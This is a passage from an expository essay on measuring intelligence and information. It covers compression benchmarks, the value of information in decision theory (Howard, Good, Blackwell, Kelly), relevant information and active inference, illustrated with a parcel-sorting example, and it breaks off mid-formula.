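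*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* calculates that, under certain assumptions, halving a model's excess loss, the part that better prediction could remove, doubles how long the model can go undetected in a Turing test. Suppose a judge who knows exactly how people write wants 10 bits of evidence, or odds of about 1,000 to 1, before calling a writer a machine. A machine with an excess loss of 0.1 bits per character lasts about 100 characters, and one with 0.05 lasts about 200.

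The Hutter Prize applies this idea by having contestants compress enwik9, with the size of the decompression program counted toward the total. The reason given on its page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, is that intelligence is a "slippery concept" but "file sizes are hard numbers". The record is about 110 megabytes, and the prize has paid out €29,945 so far.

That record comes to about 0.88 bits per byte. Mahoney's *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* gives Shannon's 1950 estimate of the limit for written English as about 1 bit per character, and his *Ph.D. Dissertation Status* gives the range as 0.6 to 1.3. Shannon based the estimate on how well people could guess the next character of a book. The book and enwik9 aren't strictly comparable, because enwik9 is full of repetitive markup. Even so, the record is within the human range, though part of the progress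 had little to do with understanding. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll won the eighth award in October 2024 with *fx2-cmix*, and the changes they list include a transform made for Wikipedia and a new order for the articles. Such changes shorten this file without making the program better at much else. Mahoney's argument is about a compressor that has reached the limit, so we can't infer from it how much ability to expect from one that is still some distance away.

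### Do better compressors score higher on benchmarks?

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 public language models on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area, they gathered roughly 100 million characters of recent text (web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers) to reduce the chance that the models had already seen it. They gave each model the same amount of preceding text and measured its log loss in bits per character. The average benchmark score rose almost in a straight line as the bits per character fell, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error around the line of 3.1 percentage points.

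This result works well for separating weak models from strong ones, but it is less useful for choosing between two similar models. If their errors are independent, the predicted difference between them is typically off by about 4.4 points. The text being compressed also has to match the skill being tested. When Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code, the correlation weakened considerably.

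Later work on code has corrected their claim that the linear relationship is a "universal principle". Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, repeated the coding comparison with newer models and found no clear correlation. They blamed the narrow choice of Python benchmarks and the way the tests scored raw models, which may be able to solve a problem but leave the answer blank or format it wrongly. They therefore trained every model briefly on the same 4,995 questions and answers, to teach it the expected format without adding new knowledge. On one set of Python problems, this reduced the blank answers given by StarCoder2-3B, a small model, from 136 to 1.

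With this correction, a wider range of tasks and a new collection of code, Xuyang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. In a logarithmic relationship, equal reductions in bits per character multiply the score by equal factors. If a reduction of 0.1 raises the score from 20% to 30%, another 0.1 raises it to 45%. This can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%. They report a typical error of 0.057 for the logarithmic curve and 0.115 for a straight line, but these may be in different units, because the curve predicts the logarithm of the score and the line predicts the score itself. The fit was worse for individual tasks and for the database language SQL. They concluded that it isn't yet accurate enough to calculate a model's coding ability from its compression.

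*Uncheatable Eval* (2026) tests 80 base models (models before any fine-tuning) on newly published text in 14 categories. It confirms that compression is largely a general skill. Models' compression rates on different types of text are strongly correlated (0.803 to 0.969 across five broad types), and models that compress technical text better tend to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. But models also have specialties. Those that compress scientific papers better than their overall level predicts tend to do the same for code (a correlation of 0.838). A similar link exists between news and fiction (0.812), but almost none between code and news (−0.015). Someone choosing a model for programming would miss this difference if they looked only at a single compression score.

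Evidence on individual tasks is less favorable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reanalyzed models from two existing projects and in most cases found no predictable law for how task performance changes with scale. Performance improved suddenly on some tasks, got worse before improving on others, and showed no trend on still others. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. These findings are compatible with the strong correlation in the 2024 study, because Huang and colleagues limited their claim to well-trained models that already had the relevant abilities.

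### From correlation to measurement

A benchmark score can rise without any improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Huang and colleagues found signs that the Qwen models, made by Alibaba, had seen training questions from two mathematics benchmarks and test questions from one of them. They fitted the line without the three Qwen models, all of which scored above it. Excluding them was reasonable, but it means the mathematics correlation describes only models that passed the check.

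Contamination, where test text also appears in the training data, improves a model's compression figure without improving its ability. Suppose a model needs 0.60 bits per character on new text, but has memorized a tenth of the test file and needs almost no bits for that part. Its average falls to 0.54 bits per character. Testing on recently published text doesn't rule this out, since programmers copy old code into new projects. Xuyang and colleagues used repositories created between May and November 2024, and still had to search them for near-duplicates of older code.

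Fine-tuning can also make a model compress text worse without making it less capable. Most people use models that developers have trained further to answer questions in a consistent style. If a correct answer has 16 equally common phrasings, a base model that gives each a probability of 1/16 needs 4 bits to encode the one that appears. A fine-tuned model that gives its usual phrasing a probability of 0.985 and each of the others 0.001 needs 9.34 bits on average, although it is just as likely to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues tested only base models because they consider fine-tuned models no longer general-purpose compressors. The correlation they found therefore doesn't show that compression can rank fine-tuned models.

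Even with clean data and base models, compression and benchmark scores could rise together because both depend on the size of the model and the amount and quality of its training data. Holding some of these causes fixed can help test this. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who kept the training data the same while varying the model's size, architecture, training settings and tokenizer. Models with the same loss had the same capabilities. This is good evidence that loss can measure ability among models trained on the same data.

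The link between lower loss and better performance doesn't carry over to models trained on different data. Finzi and colleagues trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on games with the final position first. Working out the position from the moves is straightforward, but recovering the moves from the position is hard, and the models given the position first had a higher loss. They still did as well as the other models at solving chess puzzles after fine-tuning, and significantly better at judging which side was ahead. Chemical data also give reason for caution. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which pretraining on such data did little for some tasks and made others worse.

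### Forecasters with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues explain the chess result by separating what a forecaster has learned from what still looks random to him. They consider only programs that finish within a time limit T, and choose the program P* that minimizes program length plus expected log loss:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The length of this program, |P*|, is the *epiplexity* of the data, and the program's expected log loss is the time-bounded entropy. Their sum is the two-part code length from minimum description length, with a limit on the program's running time.

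A forecaster's uncertainty, measured in bits, depends on his computing power as well as on what he has observed. Suppose the sorting machine picks bins with a cryptographic random-number generator that starts from a secret 128-bit key. The key determines every landing, so the Shannon entropy of a million landings is at most 128 bits, and Solomonoff's mixture would soon predict them. A forecaster with a realistic computer can't find the key and needs almost 3 bits per parcel, or about 3 million bits in total. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If secure generators exist, their output has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because it contains nothing that a feasible program could learn.

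Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks, because searching through all the programs is impractical. Their simpler method subtracts the final loss from the loss at each training step and adds up the differences. For the chute above an unknown bin, the losses are 3, 0, 0 and so on, which gives 3 bits. For parcels that scatter unpredictably, the loss stays at 3 and the estimate is zero. They call this method crude and also use a more rigorous one. The rigorous method typically takes 2 to 10 times as long and gives estimates several times smaller, but it usually ranks datasets in a similar order.

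In a comparison of equal amounts of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the most epiplexity and the images the least. Over 99% of the information in the images was random detail, such as the exact values of pixels. Text's higher epiplexity may help explain why training on it gives models such broadly useful abilities.

Epiplexity is a property of a dataset for a given amount of computation, and it would make a poor intelligence score. Finzi and colleagues stress that a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to its task. More structure doesn't always mean better prediction either. In one experiment, a network had to predict the later states of a row of cells that changed according to a simple rule. As computation increased, epiplexity rose and then fell abruptly, probably because the best model had switched from using a collection of learned patterns to applying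 the rule step by step.

### Background detail and the bit that matters

Log loss counts a bit about something trivial the same as a bit about something vital. Suppose the record of each parcel includes its bin and the flickering of a lamp over the belt, which takes 40 bits to describe. The warehouse cares only whether the parcel is heading for the shredder. This has a probability of 1/8, so its entropy is

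1/8 × log₂ 8 + 7/8 × log₂ (8/7) ≈ 0.54 bits

One model predicts the lamp's flickering slightly better than chance and encodes it in 38 bits, but it can't predict anything about the bins. A second model always predicts correctly whether the parcel is heading for the shredder, but does no better than chance on the lamp.

| Model | Lamp | Bin | Total per parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the lamp slightly better | 38 bits | 3 bits | 41 bits |
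| Always foresees the shredder | 40 bits | 2.46 bits | 42.46 bits |

The lamp model compresses the record better by almost 1.5 bits per parcel. But someone with a lever that diverts parcels could use the other model to save every parcel from the shredder, while the lamp model wouldn't help them tell which parcels to divert.

Language models provide a real example of a few bits mattering far more than the rest. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a small model drafts an answer, asks a stronger model up to ten yes-or-no questions, and revises the draft. The stronger model's replies, one bit each, closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. Together, the replies were 0.06% to 0.4% of the text's original size.

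Defenders of compression reply that once a model has learned the easy regularities, it can reduce its loss further only by working out things that take understanding. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. The criminal's name is revealed near the end of a murder mystery, and a model that can predict it must have worked it out from the evidence. Predicting the book can take reasoning that the novelist didn't need, because the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and invented the clues afterward.

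An experiment by Finzi and colleagues suggests that a model can learn to make inferences that the program generating its data never made. They applied a simple rule four times to a random row of 32 black and white cells, hid some of the starting cells and trained a language model to predict the result. The model's loss fell to the lowest possible level, in a way that fits a strategy of considering every combination of hidden cells and ruling out those that didn't match. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, so some useful inferences may be impractical to learn.

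Compression can also produce some problem-solving ability without a large training dataset. CompressARC, described in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, looks for a short description of each visual puzzle separately. According to ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, it solves about 20% to 34% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% of those in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that works differently, solves about 45% and 8%.

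The reply is more convincing about what training can teach than about what a compression score can measure. At 1 bit per character, a novel of 500,000 characters takes about 500,000 bits. If there are eight equally likely suspects, solving the murder saves 3 bits, or 0.0006% of the total, and a slightly better grasp of the author's punctuation could save more. Averaged over many such novels, a model's loss is at least as high as an ideal forecaster's at every point in the text, so an average excess below 1 bit per novel would guarantee that the model gave the murderer a geometric average probability of at least 1/2. To use this guarantee, a tester would have to know the minimum possible loss to within 1 bit, but Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character leaves it uncertain by 350,000 bits. The tester could score only the forecast of the murderer's name, which would show directly whether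 the model had solved the case, but this would require the tester to decide which bits matter.

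## Pricing information by the decisions it improves

In decision theory, the value of information is how much it increases expected utility when someone learns it before choosing what to do. If no possible answer to a question would change the choice, learning the answer has no value.

### The stop button

Suppose the sorting line has a button that stops the belt before the parcel drops. A worker can ask one question about the parcel before deciding whether to press the button. A shredded parcel is a loss of 100. Stopping the belt saves the parcel, but the delay is a loss of 10. The other seven bins cause no loss. Without any information, letting the belt run loses 100 × 1/8 = 12.5 on average, so the worker always stops it and loses 10.

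The value of an answer Y is

V(Y) = Σ p(y) maxₐ EU(a|y) − maxₐ EU(a)

The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after each possible answer, averaged over the answers, minus the expected utility of the best action without asking. For example, the worker might ask whether the bin's number is odd or even. "Even" rules out the shredder, so he lets the belt run and loses nothing. "Odd" raises the probability of the shredder to 1/4, so running the belt would lose 25 on average, and he stops it and loses 10. His average loss is now 5 instead of 10, so the question is worth 5.

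| Question | Bits in the answer | Average loss after asking | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| What color is the parcel? (a fair coin, independent of the bin) | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Is the bin odd or even? | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Is it bin 1? | 0.54 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Which bin is it? | 3 | 1.25 | 8.75 |

Ranking these questions by bits gives a different order from ranking them by value. Asking "is it bin 1?" gives the fewest bits, yet it is worth as much as learning the exact bin. Answers that give the same number of bits can also differ in value. If the worker finds the bin with three halving questions, first asking whether its number is odd or even, each answer gives 1 bit, but the three answers add 5, 2.5 and 1.25 to his expected utility.

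The values depend on the stakes and on what the worker can do. Without the button, every question in the table would be worth nothing. If the shredder destroyed goods worth only 30, the worker would let the belt run even after hearing "odd", so the odd-or-even question would be worth nothing, while "is it bin 1?" would still be worth 2.5. Each question would provide the same number of bits in all these cases.

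### Entropy as one measure of uncertainty among many

*On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) measures an experiment by the mutual information between its result and an unknown quantity, which is the average fall in that quantity's entropy. Lindley intended this measure for experiments meant to "gain knowledge about the world" and not to reach a decision. It is reasonable when nobody yet knows how people will use the results. If the unknown is the parcel's bin and color together, asking about the color scores the same as asking whether the bin is odd or even.

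DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, kept Lindley's approach but allowed other measures of uncertainty in place of entropy. An uncertainty function gives every probability distribution a non-negative number, and the information in an experiment is the expected fall in that number. If we know the available actions and their losses, we can get the function from them. For the stop button, with p as the probability of bin 1, it is the expected loss of the best action:

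U(p) = min(100p, 10)

This starts at 10. It falls to 0 if the answer is "even" and stays at 10 if the answer is "odd", so it falls by 5 on average, which is the value of the question. In DeGroot's terms, the value of information is a reduction in uncertainty, and the disagreement is about how to measure uncertainty. Entropy is the right function for someone who only has to state probabilities and is scored by log loss. In a later paper, *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot argues that measures based on utility and measures based only on probability are less distinct than they seem.

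The choice of uncertainty function also affects when to stop asking questions. DeGroot studied the rule of experimenting until uncertainty falls to a chosen level, a rule Lindley had used with entropy. A worker who asks halving questions until the entropy is zero always asks three. A worker who uses U(p) presses the button for exactly the same parcels but asks only 1.75 questions on average, because they can stop as soon as an answer rules out bin 1.

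### Howard's clairvoyant

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) starts from the objection that Shannon's measure ignores consequences. Howard proposed asking how much a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity. Howard and Matheson (1984) reprint the paper in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

His example is a company bidding for a contract. Its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, independently of the cost. The best bid is 1.25. It wins with probability 3/8 and earns 0.75 on average when it wins, so the expected profit is 27/96, or about 0.28. Learning the cost in advance would raise the expected profit by only 1/96, but learning the lowest rival bid would raise it by 27/96, doubling it.

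If we record both quantities to the nearest hundredth, the cost takes about 6.64 bits and the rival bid about 7.64. Knowing the rival bid takes about 15% more bits but is worth 27 times as much, because the company can then bid just below the rival, or not bid at all if the rival's price is below its own expected cost.

Learning both quantities is worth 29/96, which is more than the sum of their separate values. The values of independent quantities need not add up, even though their bits do. In the parcel example, each of the three halving questions would be worth 5 if asked alone, but all three together are worth only 8.75, not 15. Valuing a system's sensors one at a time and adding the results can therefore overestimate or underestimate what they are worth together.

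The value of perfect information is also the most that any information about the same unknown can be worth. Howard therefore advises the company not to hire accountants to study its costs unless they charge much less than 1/96. Likewise, no sensor that reports on the bin can be worth more than 8.75 per parcel to the worker, however many bits it supplies.

These prices are averages over what someone might learn. *Value of Information Lotteries*, Howard's 1967 sequel, shows that learning the cost leaves the company's profit unchanged with probability 19/32 and reduces it with probability 7/32. For instance, a company that learns its cost is low will lower its bid, and it earns less if the original bid would have won.

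### Good's argument for free evidence

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, on average, free evidence cannot make a decision worse. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reduces the proof to one inequality. Let g(k,j) be the amount that result k contributes to the expected utility of act j, already weighted by the probability of k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k,j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k,j)

The left side is the expected utility of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the expected utility of choosing without seeing it. Someone who sees the result can pick a different act for each result or the same act every time, so his expected utility is at least as high as that of someone who chooses without seeing it. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the result, as with the parcel's color.

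The idea predates Good's paper. Skyrms reports that Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves the observer unsure of what he saw. Suppose a blurred photograph is equally likely to leave the worker 90% sure that the bin is odd or 90% sure that it is even. If the bin looks even, the probability of the shredder is 2.5%, so he lets the belt run and loses 2.5 on average. If the bin looks odd, he stops the belt for 10. His average loss is 6.25, so the photograph is worth 3.75.

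Skyrms notes that the proof assumes looking does not change the situation. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker expects to update his probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who believes that a mindworm will make him conclude the opposite of whatever the experiment shows has good reason to refuse the experiment. So an agent that turns down free information isn't necessarily making a mistake, since it may expect to misuse the information.

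The proof also depends on which decision theory the agent follows. Good used Leonard Savage's theory, in which the agent's choice of act doesn't change the probabilities of the states. Evidential decision theory judges an act by the outcomes it would be evidence for, and the result fails under that theory. Skyrms's counterexample uses Newcomb's problem, in which a person can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the person to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. If her predictions are 90% accurate, evidential decision theory values taking only the opaque box at $900,000 and taking both at $101,000.

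Suppose she offers a free look inside the opaque box before the choice, and her predictions are just as accurate for people who accept. Once the person has seen inside, he will take both boxes, because that always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. Accepting the look is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty. An evidential decision theorist would refuse the look, and by his own calculation would pay up to $799,000 to avoid it.

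*Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also fails, under plausible decision rules, for agents whose probabilities are imprecise, such as someone who will say only that the shredder's probability is between 5% and 20%. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and reexamines the proof's assumptions. The inequality is sound, so these objections concern which agents and situations it applies to.

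### When one signal is better for everyone

Bits rank the three clues in the same order as their values if they measure information about what the worker needs to know, which is whether the parcel is heading for bin 1. On that question, the color gives 0 bits, odd or even gives 0.14, and "is it bin 1?" gives 0.54. But even when the target is right, more mutual information doesn't guarantee a better decision.

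Suppose the worker can buy one of two warning lights. The red light comes on for one in five parcels heading for the shredder and never for a safe one. The green light comes on for one in five safe parcels and never for one heading for the shredder.

| Signal | Bits about whether it is bin 1 | Value if stopping costs 10 | Value if stopping costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0.078 | 0 | 1 |
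| Green light | 0.037 | 1.75 | 0 |

The red light gives about twice as many bits as the green light. But the probability of the shredder is still about 10.3% when the red light is off, so if stopping costs 10, the worker stops the belt whether that light is on or off. The green light lets him run the belt for 17.5% of parcels, saving 10 each time. If stopping costs 60, he normally lets the belt run and stops it only when the red light is on, and the green light doesn't affect his decision.

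David Blackwell worked out when one signal is at least as good as another for every decision-maker. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives three equivalent conditions for a signal μ to be at least as informative as a signal ν:

- every decision-maker who updates by Bayes' rule can do at least as well with μ as with ν
- someone who has μ can produce ν by adding random noise
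- μ reduces expected uncertainty by at least as much as ν for every concave uncertainty function (one that no experiment can raise on average)

For example, someone who knows whether the bin is odd or even can produce a blurred reading by reversing one answer in ten at random, so the exact reading is at least as good for everyone. Adding noise cannot turn the red light's signal into the green light's, or the reverse. Entropy is one of the concave functions in the third condition, so a signal that is better for everyone gives at least as much mutual information. However, a signal that gives more mutual information may not be better for everyone.

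Blackwell took his definition of "more informative" from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, for every possible set of actions, a decision-maker using it can achieve every pattern of losses that is achievable with the other. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) strengthens Blackwell's result by fixing the prior probabilities and the set of actions, so that only the decision-maker's utilities vary.

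*Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) points out that when there are only two possibilities, such as shredder or no shredder, the comparison depends only on two kinds of error. With the red light, the worker can save a fifth of the parcels heading for the shredder without ever stopping the belt unnecessarily. With the green light, he can save all of them while still letting a fifth of the safe parcels through. Neither light can do what the other does, so neither is better for everyone.

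Blackwell's condition leaves many pairs of signals unranked. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two rankings that cover more of the cases in which one signal intuitively seems more informative, and applies them to decisions with two actions. A seller who calls one sensor "more informative" than another should say whether this means more bits, better results for a named class of decisions, or better results for everyone.

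### Kelly's gambler

Bits do measure the value of a signal for one kind of decision-maker. John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, noted that people were designing radar detectors to maximize Shannon's information rate even though no coding was involved. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, called this practice unjustified "without further analysis" and looked for a situation in which the rate would matter without coding. His example was a gambler who receives information by private wire before placing his bets.

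Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on where each parcel will land and pays 8 for every 1 staked on the correct bin. These odds are fair, because each bin has a probability of 1/8. The gambler reinvests everything he wins. If V₀ is his starting capital and V_N his capital after N parcels, his growth rate is the long-run value of

G = (1/N) log₂(V_N/V₀)

A growth rate of 1 bit doubles his money with each parcel. Let b(x|y) be the share of his capital that he puts on bin x after signal y, and let α(x) be the payout for each 1 staked on that bin. Then

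G = Σ p(x,y) log₂ b(x|y) + Σ p(x) log₂ α(x)

He can change only the first sum, and it is largest when he divides his money in proportion to his updated probabilities, b(x|y) = p(x|y). It then equals −H(X|Y). When the odds are fair, α(x) = 1/p(x), so the second sum equals H(X). His best growth rate is therefore H(X) − H(X|Y), the mutual information between the bin and the signal.

If the gambler learns whether the bin is odd or even, he puts a quarter of his money on each of the four remaining bins and always doubles his money, so his growth rate is 1 bit. If he learns whether it is bin 1, the answer is yes for one parcel in eight, and he multiplies his money by 8. For the other seven, he puts a seventh of his money on each remaining bin and multiplies it by 8/7. His growth rate is 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.193 ≈ 0.54 bits. He therefore prefers to hear "odd or even", while the worker at the stop button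 prefers to hear whether it is bin 1.

The logarithm comes from reinvestment. Each bet multiplies the gambler's capital, so the logarithms of the multipliers add up, and the law of large numbers applies to their average. Kelly stresses that the logarithm has nothing to do with how much the gambler values money. Suppose the wire correctly predicts a coin toss 75% of the time and the bets pay even money. Staking everything on each toss gives the highest expected capital, about 3,325 times the original after 20 tosses, but the gambler has a 99.7% chance of being broke by then. Staking half the capital each time gives the maximum growth rate of 0.19 bits, or about 14%, per toss.

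A gambler who cannot reinvest his winnings has no reason to maximize the logarithm of his wealth. Kelly imagines one whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not his winnings, and says that he should maximize his expected winnings instead. At the parcel bookmaker's odds, this man expects a profit of $1 per bet if he knows whether the bin is odd or even, which gives him 1 bit, and the same profit if he knows whether it is bin 1, which gives him 0.54 bits.

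Even if the odds aren't fair, the wire raises the growth rate by exactly the mutual information, as long as the bookmaker keeps nothing for himself (the reciprocals of the payouts add up to 1). The growth rate itself no longer equals the mutual information, but the second sum in the formula is the same with or without the wire, so it doesn't affect the increase.

This fails once the bookmaker takes a share. Suppose he pays only 4 for every 1 staked on the right bin. Without information, the gambler's best choice is not to bet. If he knows that the bin is odd, he can put a quarter of his money on each of the four odd bins, but he only gets his money back, so that bit is worth nothing. Knowing whether it is bin 1 gives him fewer bits but is worth more, because he can multiply his money by 4 once in eight parcels and not bet on the others, which gives a growth rate of 0.25 bits per parcel.

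### The fewest bits a task needs

Daniel Polani, Naftali Tishby and others ask how few bits an agent needs to earn a given reward, rather than how much a given number of bits is worth. *Look-Ahead Relevant Information* (van Dijk and Polani, 2011) starts from the energy animals use to sense and to process what they sense. If this takes a lot of energy, an animal that can do equally well with less information has an advantage.

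They use I(S;A), the mutual information between the state of the world S and the agent's action A, to measure how much information the agent takes in. It is zero if the agent does the same thing in every state, or picks actions at random with the same probabilities in every state. It is greatest if the agent takes a different action in each state. *Relevant information* is the smallest I(S;A) among policies that achieve the required performance.

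For the stop button, some levels of performance require the following amounts.

| Average loss per parcel | Fewest bits | Policy that achieves this |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Always stop the belt |
| 5 | 0.12 | Stop it for 92% of parcels heading for bin 1 and 33% of the rest |
| 1.25 | 0.54 | Stop it only for parcels heading for bin 1 |

Stopping the belt whenever the bin is odd also gives an average loss of 5, but uses a full bit. The policy in the table does equally well with about an eighth of that, because it doesn't separate bins that make no difference to the loss. To find such policies, van Dijk and Polani minimize

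I(S;A) − β E[U]

where E[U] is the expected reward and β sets how many bits a unit of reward is worth. A high β favors performance, and a low β favors using little information. The problem closely resembles lossy compression, in which an engineer looks for the shortest code that keeps errors within a limit. In the agent's case, the "error" is the reward that it gives up.

This combines the two accounts. Utility determines which differences between states matter, and bits measure how much information an agent needs to act on them. The number of bits is a minimum, and taking in that much doesn't guarantee success. For example, an agent that used 0.54 bits about the parcel's color would still do no better than one that always stopped the belt. Processing more information doesn't count as an achievement here either. If two agents earn the same reward, the one that uses fewer bits is more efficient.

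The basic version considers one decision at a time and takes the probabilities of the states as given. But an agent can also steer itself into situations that demand less attention. Van Dijk and Polani give the example of an animal that takes a longer route because it has fewer turnings to watch for. Their look-ahead version therefore charges each state for the information used there plus the expected cost of all the states that follow:

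I^π(sₜ) = H(Aₜ) − H(Aₜ|sₜ) + E[I^π(Sₜ₊₁)]

*Information Theory of Decisions and Actions* similarly weighs total future reward against the total information still needed, and its stated aim is a general framework, not an efficient algorithm. Suppose the worker on the sorting line could send every parcel along a detour that bypasses the shredder, at a cost of 2 per parcel. He would lose slightly more than the 1.25 he loses by checking each parcel for bin 1, but he would no longer have to check parcels. Whether the detour is better depends on how much 0.54 bits per parcel costs him.

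## Scoring plans that seek information

When an agent plans several moves ahead, some moves may be worth making only for the information they reveal. If intelligence is the reduction of uncertainty about the future, good planning ought to be the reduction of uncertainty about future trajectories. Active inference, a neuroscience theory of perception and action, and Hochberg's theory of intelligence both score plans partly in bits, and both need someone to supply a goal.

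### Solving and planning

Hochberg divides intelligence into solving, which resolves the uncertainty at the step the agent has reached, and planning, which selects the sequence of steps. He treats a goal as a chain of N subgoals. At subgoal n, Ûₙ is the goal-related information available and Uₙ is the amount the agent obtains. The solving score is

U = (1/N) Σ Uₙ/Ûₙ

An agent that extracts everything available at every step scores 1, even if the steps don't lead to the goal. A chess player can find a brilliant sequence of moves and still lose. Hochberg therefore adds a weight Rₙ (at most 1 on average) for how much each subgoal contributes to completing the goal:

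U^R = (1/N) Σ Rₙ Uₙ/Ûₙ

The planning score compares the path the agent chose with the best path, which has G steps with information Ũ available at each. If the agent plans only once, at the start, the score is

A = [(1/N) Σ Ûₙ] / [(1/G) Σ Ũ_g]

The overall score combines the two, with α + β = 1:

I = U^R (α + βA)

Suppose a worker wants to know which of eight bins a parcel is heading for. The best path is three questions that each halve the possibilities and supply 1 bit. The worker instead asks about bins 1 to 7 one at a time, and continues to bin 7 even if he finds the right bin earlier. His seven answers supply 3 bits in total on average, or 0.43 per question, so his planning score is 0.43. If every question has a weight of 1, his solving score is 1, because he gets a full answer to each. With α and β both at 1/2, his overall score is 0.71.

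The theory does not determine the values of α and β. Hochberg recognizes this difficulty and gives the example of a test on which one person uses a good method but gets the wrong answer, while another guesses correctly. The guesser would get full marks on a multiple-choice test, but an examiner who cares about the method would prefer the other person's answer.

In these formulas, the goal determines which information counts as useful, how much each subgoal contributes, and which path is best. If the worker only wanted to save parcels from the shredder, he would need only the answer about bin 1, and his other six questions would contribute nothing. He would have the same answers and the same 3 bits, but a different score. Hochberg's formulas measure progress toward a goal in bits, so they don't show that planning is itself a reduction of uncertainty.

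Hochberg also adjusts the score for difficulty. If C is the least information that the goal requires and Q is the agent's expected ability on goals of that kind, the difficulty is C/Q and the adjusted score is

Î = (C/Q) × I/Q = C × I/Q²

Halving the estimate of an agent's ability quadruples its score for the same performance. Hochberg thinks Q may be impossible to estimate for an individual agent and suggests using a population benchmark instead.

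### Uncertainty about what to do

An agent can be unsure which plan to follow even when it knows everything about the world. In *Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence*, Werner (2025) measures this uncertainty with control entropy, the entropy over the plans an agent might be following, and contrasts it with state entropy, the uncertainty about the world. A worker who knows that a parcel is heading for the shredder, but is equally likely to press the stop button or let the belt run, has 1 bit of control entropy and no state entropy. A worker who always lets the belt run and never looks at the parcels has no control entropy and 3 bits of state entropy. Making a decision reduces control entropy without teaching the agent anything about the world, so a measure that adds the two entropies would count the decision as learning about the world.

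Werner extends the idea to groups with conditional control entropy, the average uncertainty about one agent's plan when another's is known. If two workers toss a coin to decide who will watch the button, each has 1 bit of control entropy, but anyone who knows one worker's plan also knows the other's, so the conditional control entropy is 0.

He also defines the entropy of a single strategy over the futures that could follow from it. This comes closest to uncertainty about future trajectories. Always stopping the belt leaves one possible future, so its entropy is 0 bits. Always running it leaves eight, or 3 bits. Suppose the shredder destroys goods worth 30 and stopping the belt costs 10. Running the belt loses 3.75 per parcel on average, less than stopping it would, but a planner who minimized this entropy would still stop it every time.

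### Free energy

Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed, handles perception and planning with related quantities. The agent has a model p(o,s), which gives the joint probability of an observation o and a hidden state s, and a belief q(s) about the state. Its variational free energy is

F = E[log₂ q(s) − log₂ p(o,s)] = D(q(s)‖p(s|o)) − log₂ p(o)

where the average is over q. (Most of the literature uses natural logarithms, which give the same quantity in other units.) The last term is the surprise, or the model's log loss on the observation. KL divergence is never negative, so free energy is never less than the surprise.

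The worker's blurred photograph correctly shows whether a bin is odd or even nine times out of ten. Both readings are equally likely beforehand, so when the photograph shows "odd", the surprise is 1 bit. If the worker ignores it and stays at 50%, his free energy is 1.74 bits. If he raises the probability of "odd" to 90%, it falls to 1 bit. Free energy is also the sum of complexity, the divergence of the new belief from the old one, and inaccuracy, the log loss on the observation given the state, averaged over the new belief. At 90%, complexity is 0.53 bits and inaccuracy is 0.47 bits.

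Changing his beliefs can't bring the free energy below 1 bit. In *Rethinking intelligent behaviour through the lens of accurate prediction*, Poth, Tjøstheim and Stephens (2025) describe the alternative of acting on the world to make it match the prediction. But an action affects future observations, so the agent needs a way to score them in advance.

Active inference uses expected free energy for this. The agent keeps its ordinary predictions q and adds a preference distribution P̃(o), which gives high probability to observations it wants. The expected free energy of plan π is

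G(π) = E[log₂ q(s|π) − log₂ p̃(o,s)]

where p̃(o,s) is the agent's model with its preferences built in, and the average is over what the plan would bring about. If the agent will update its beliefs correctly, this becomes

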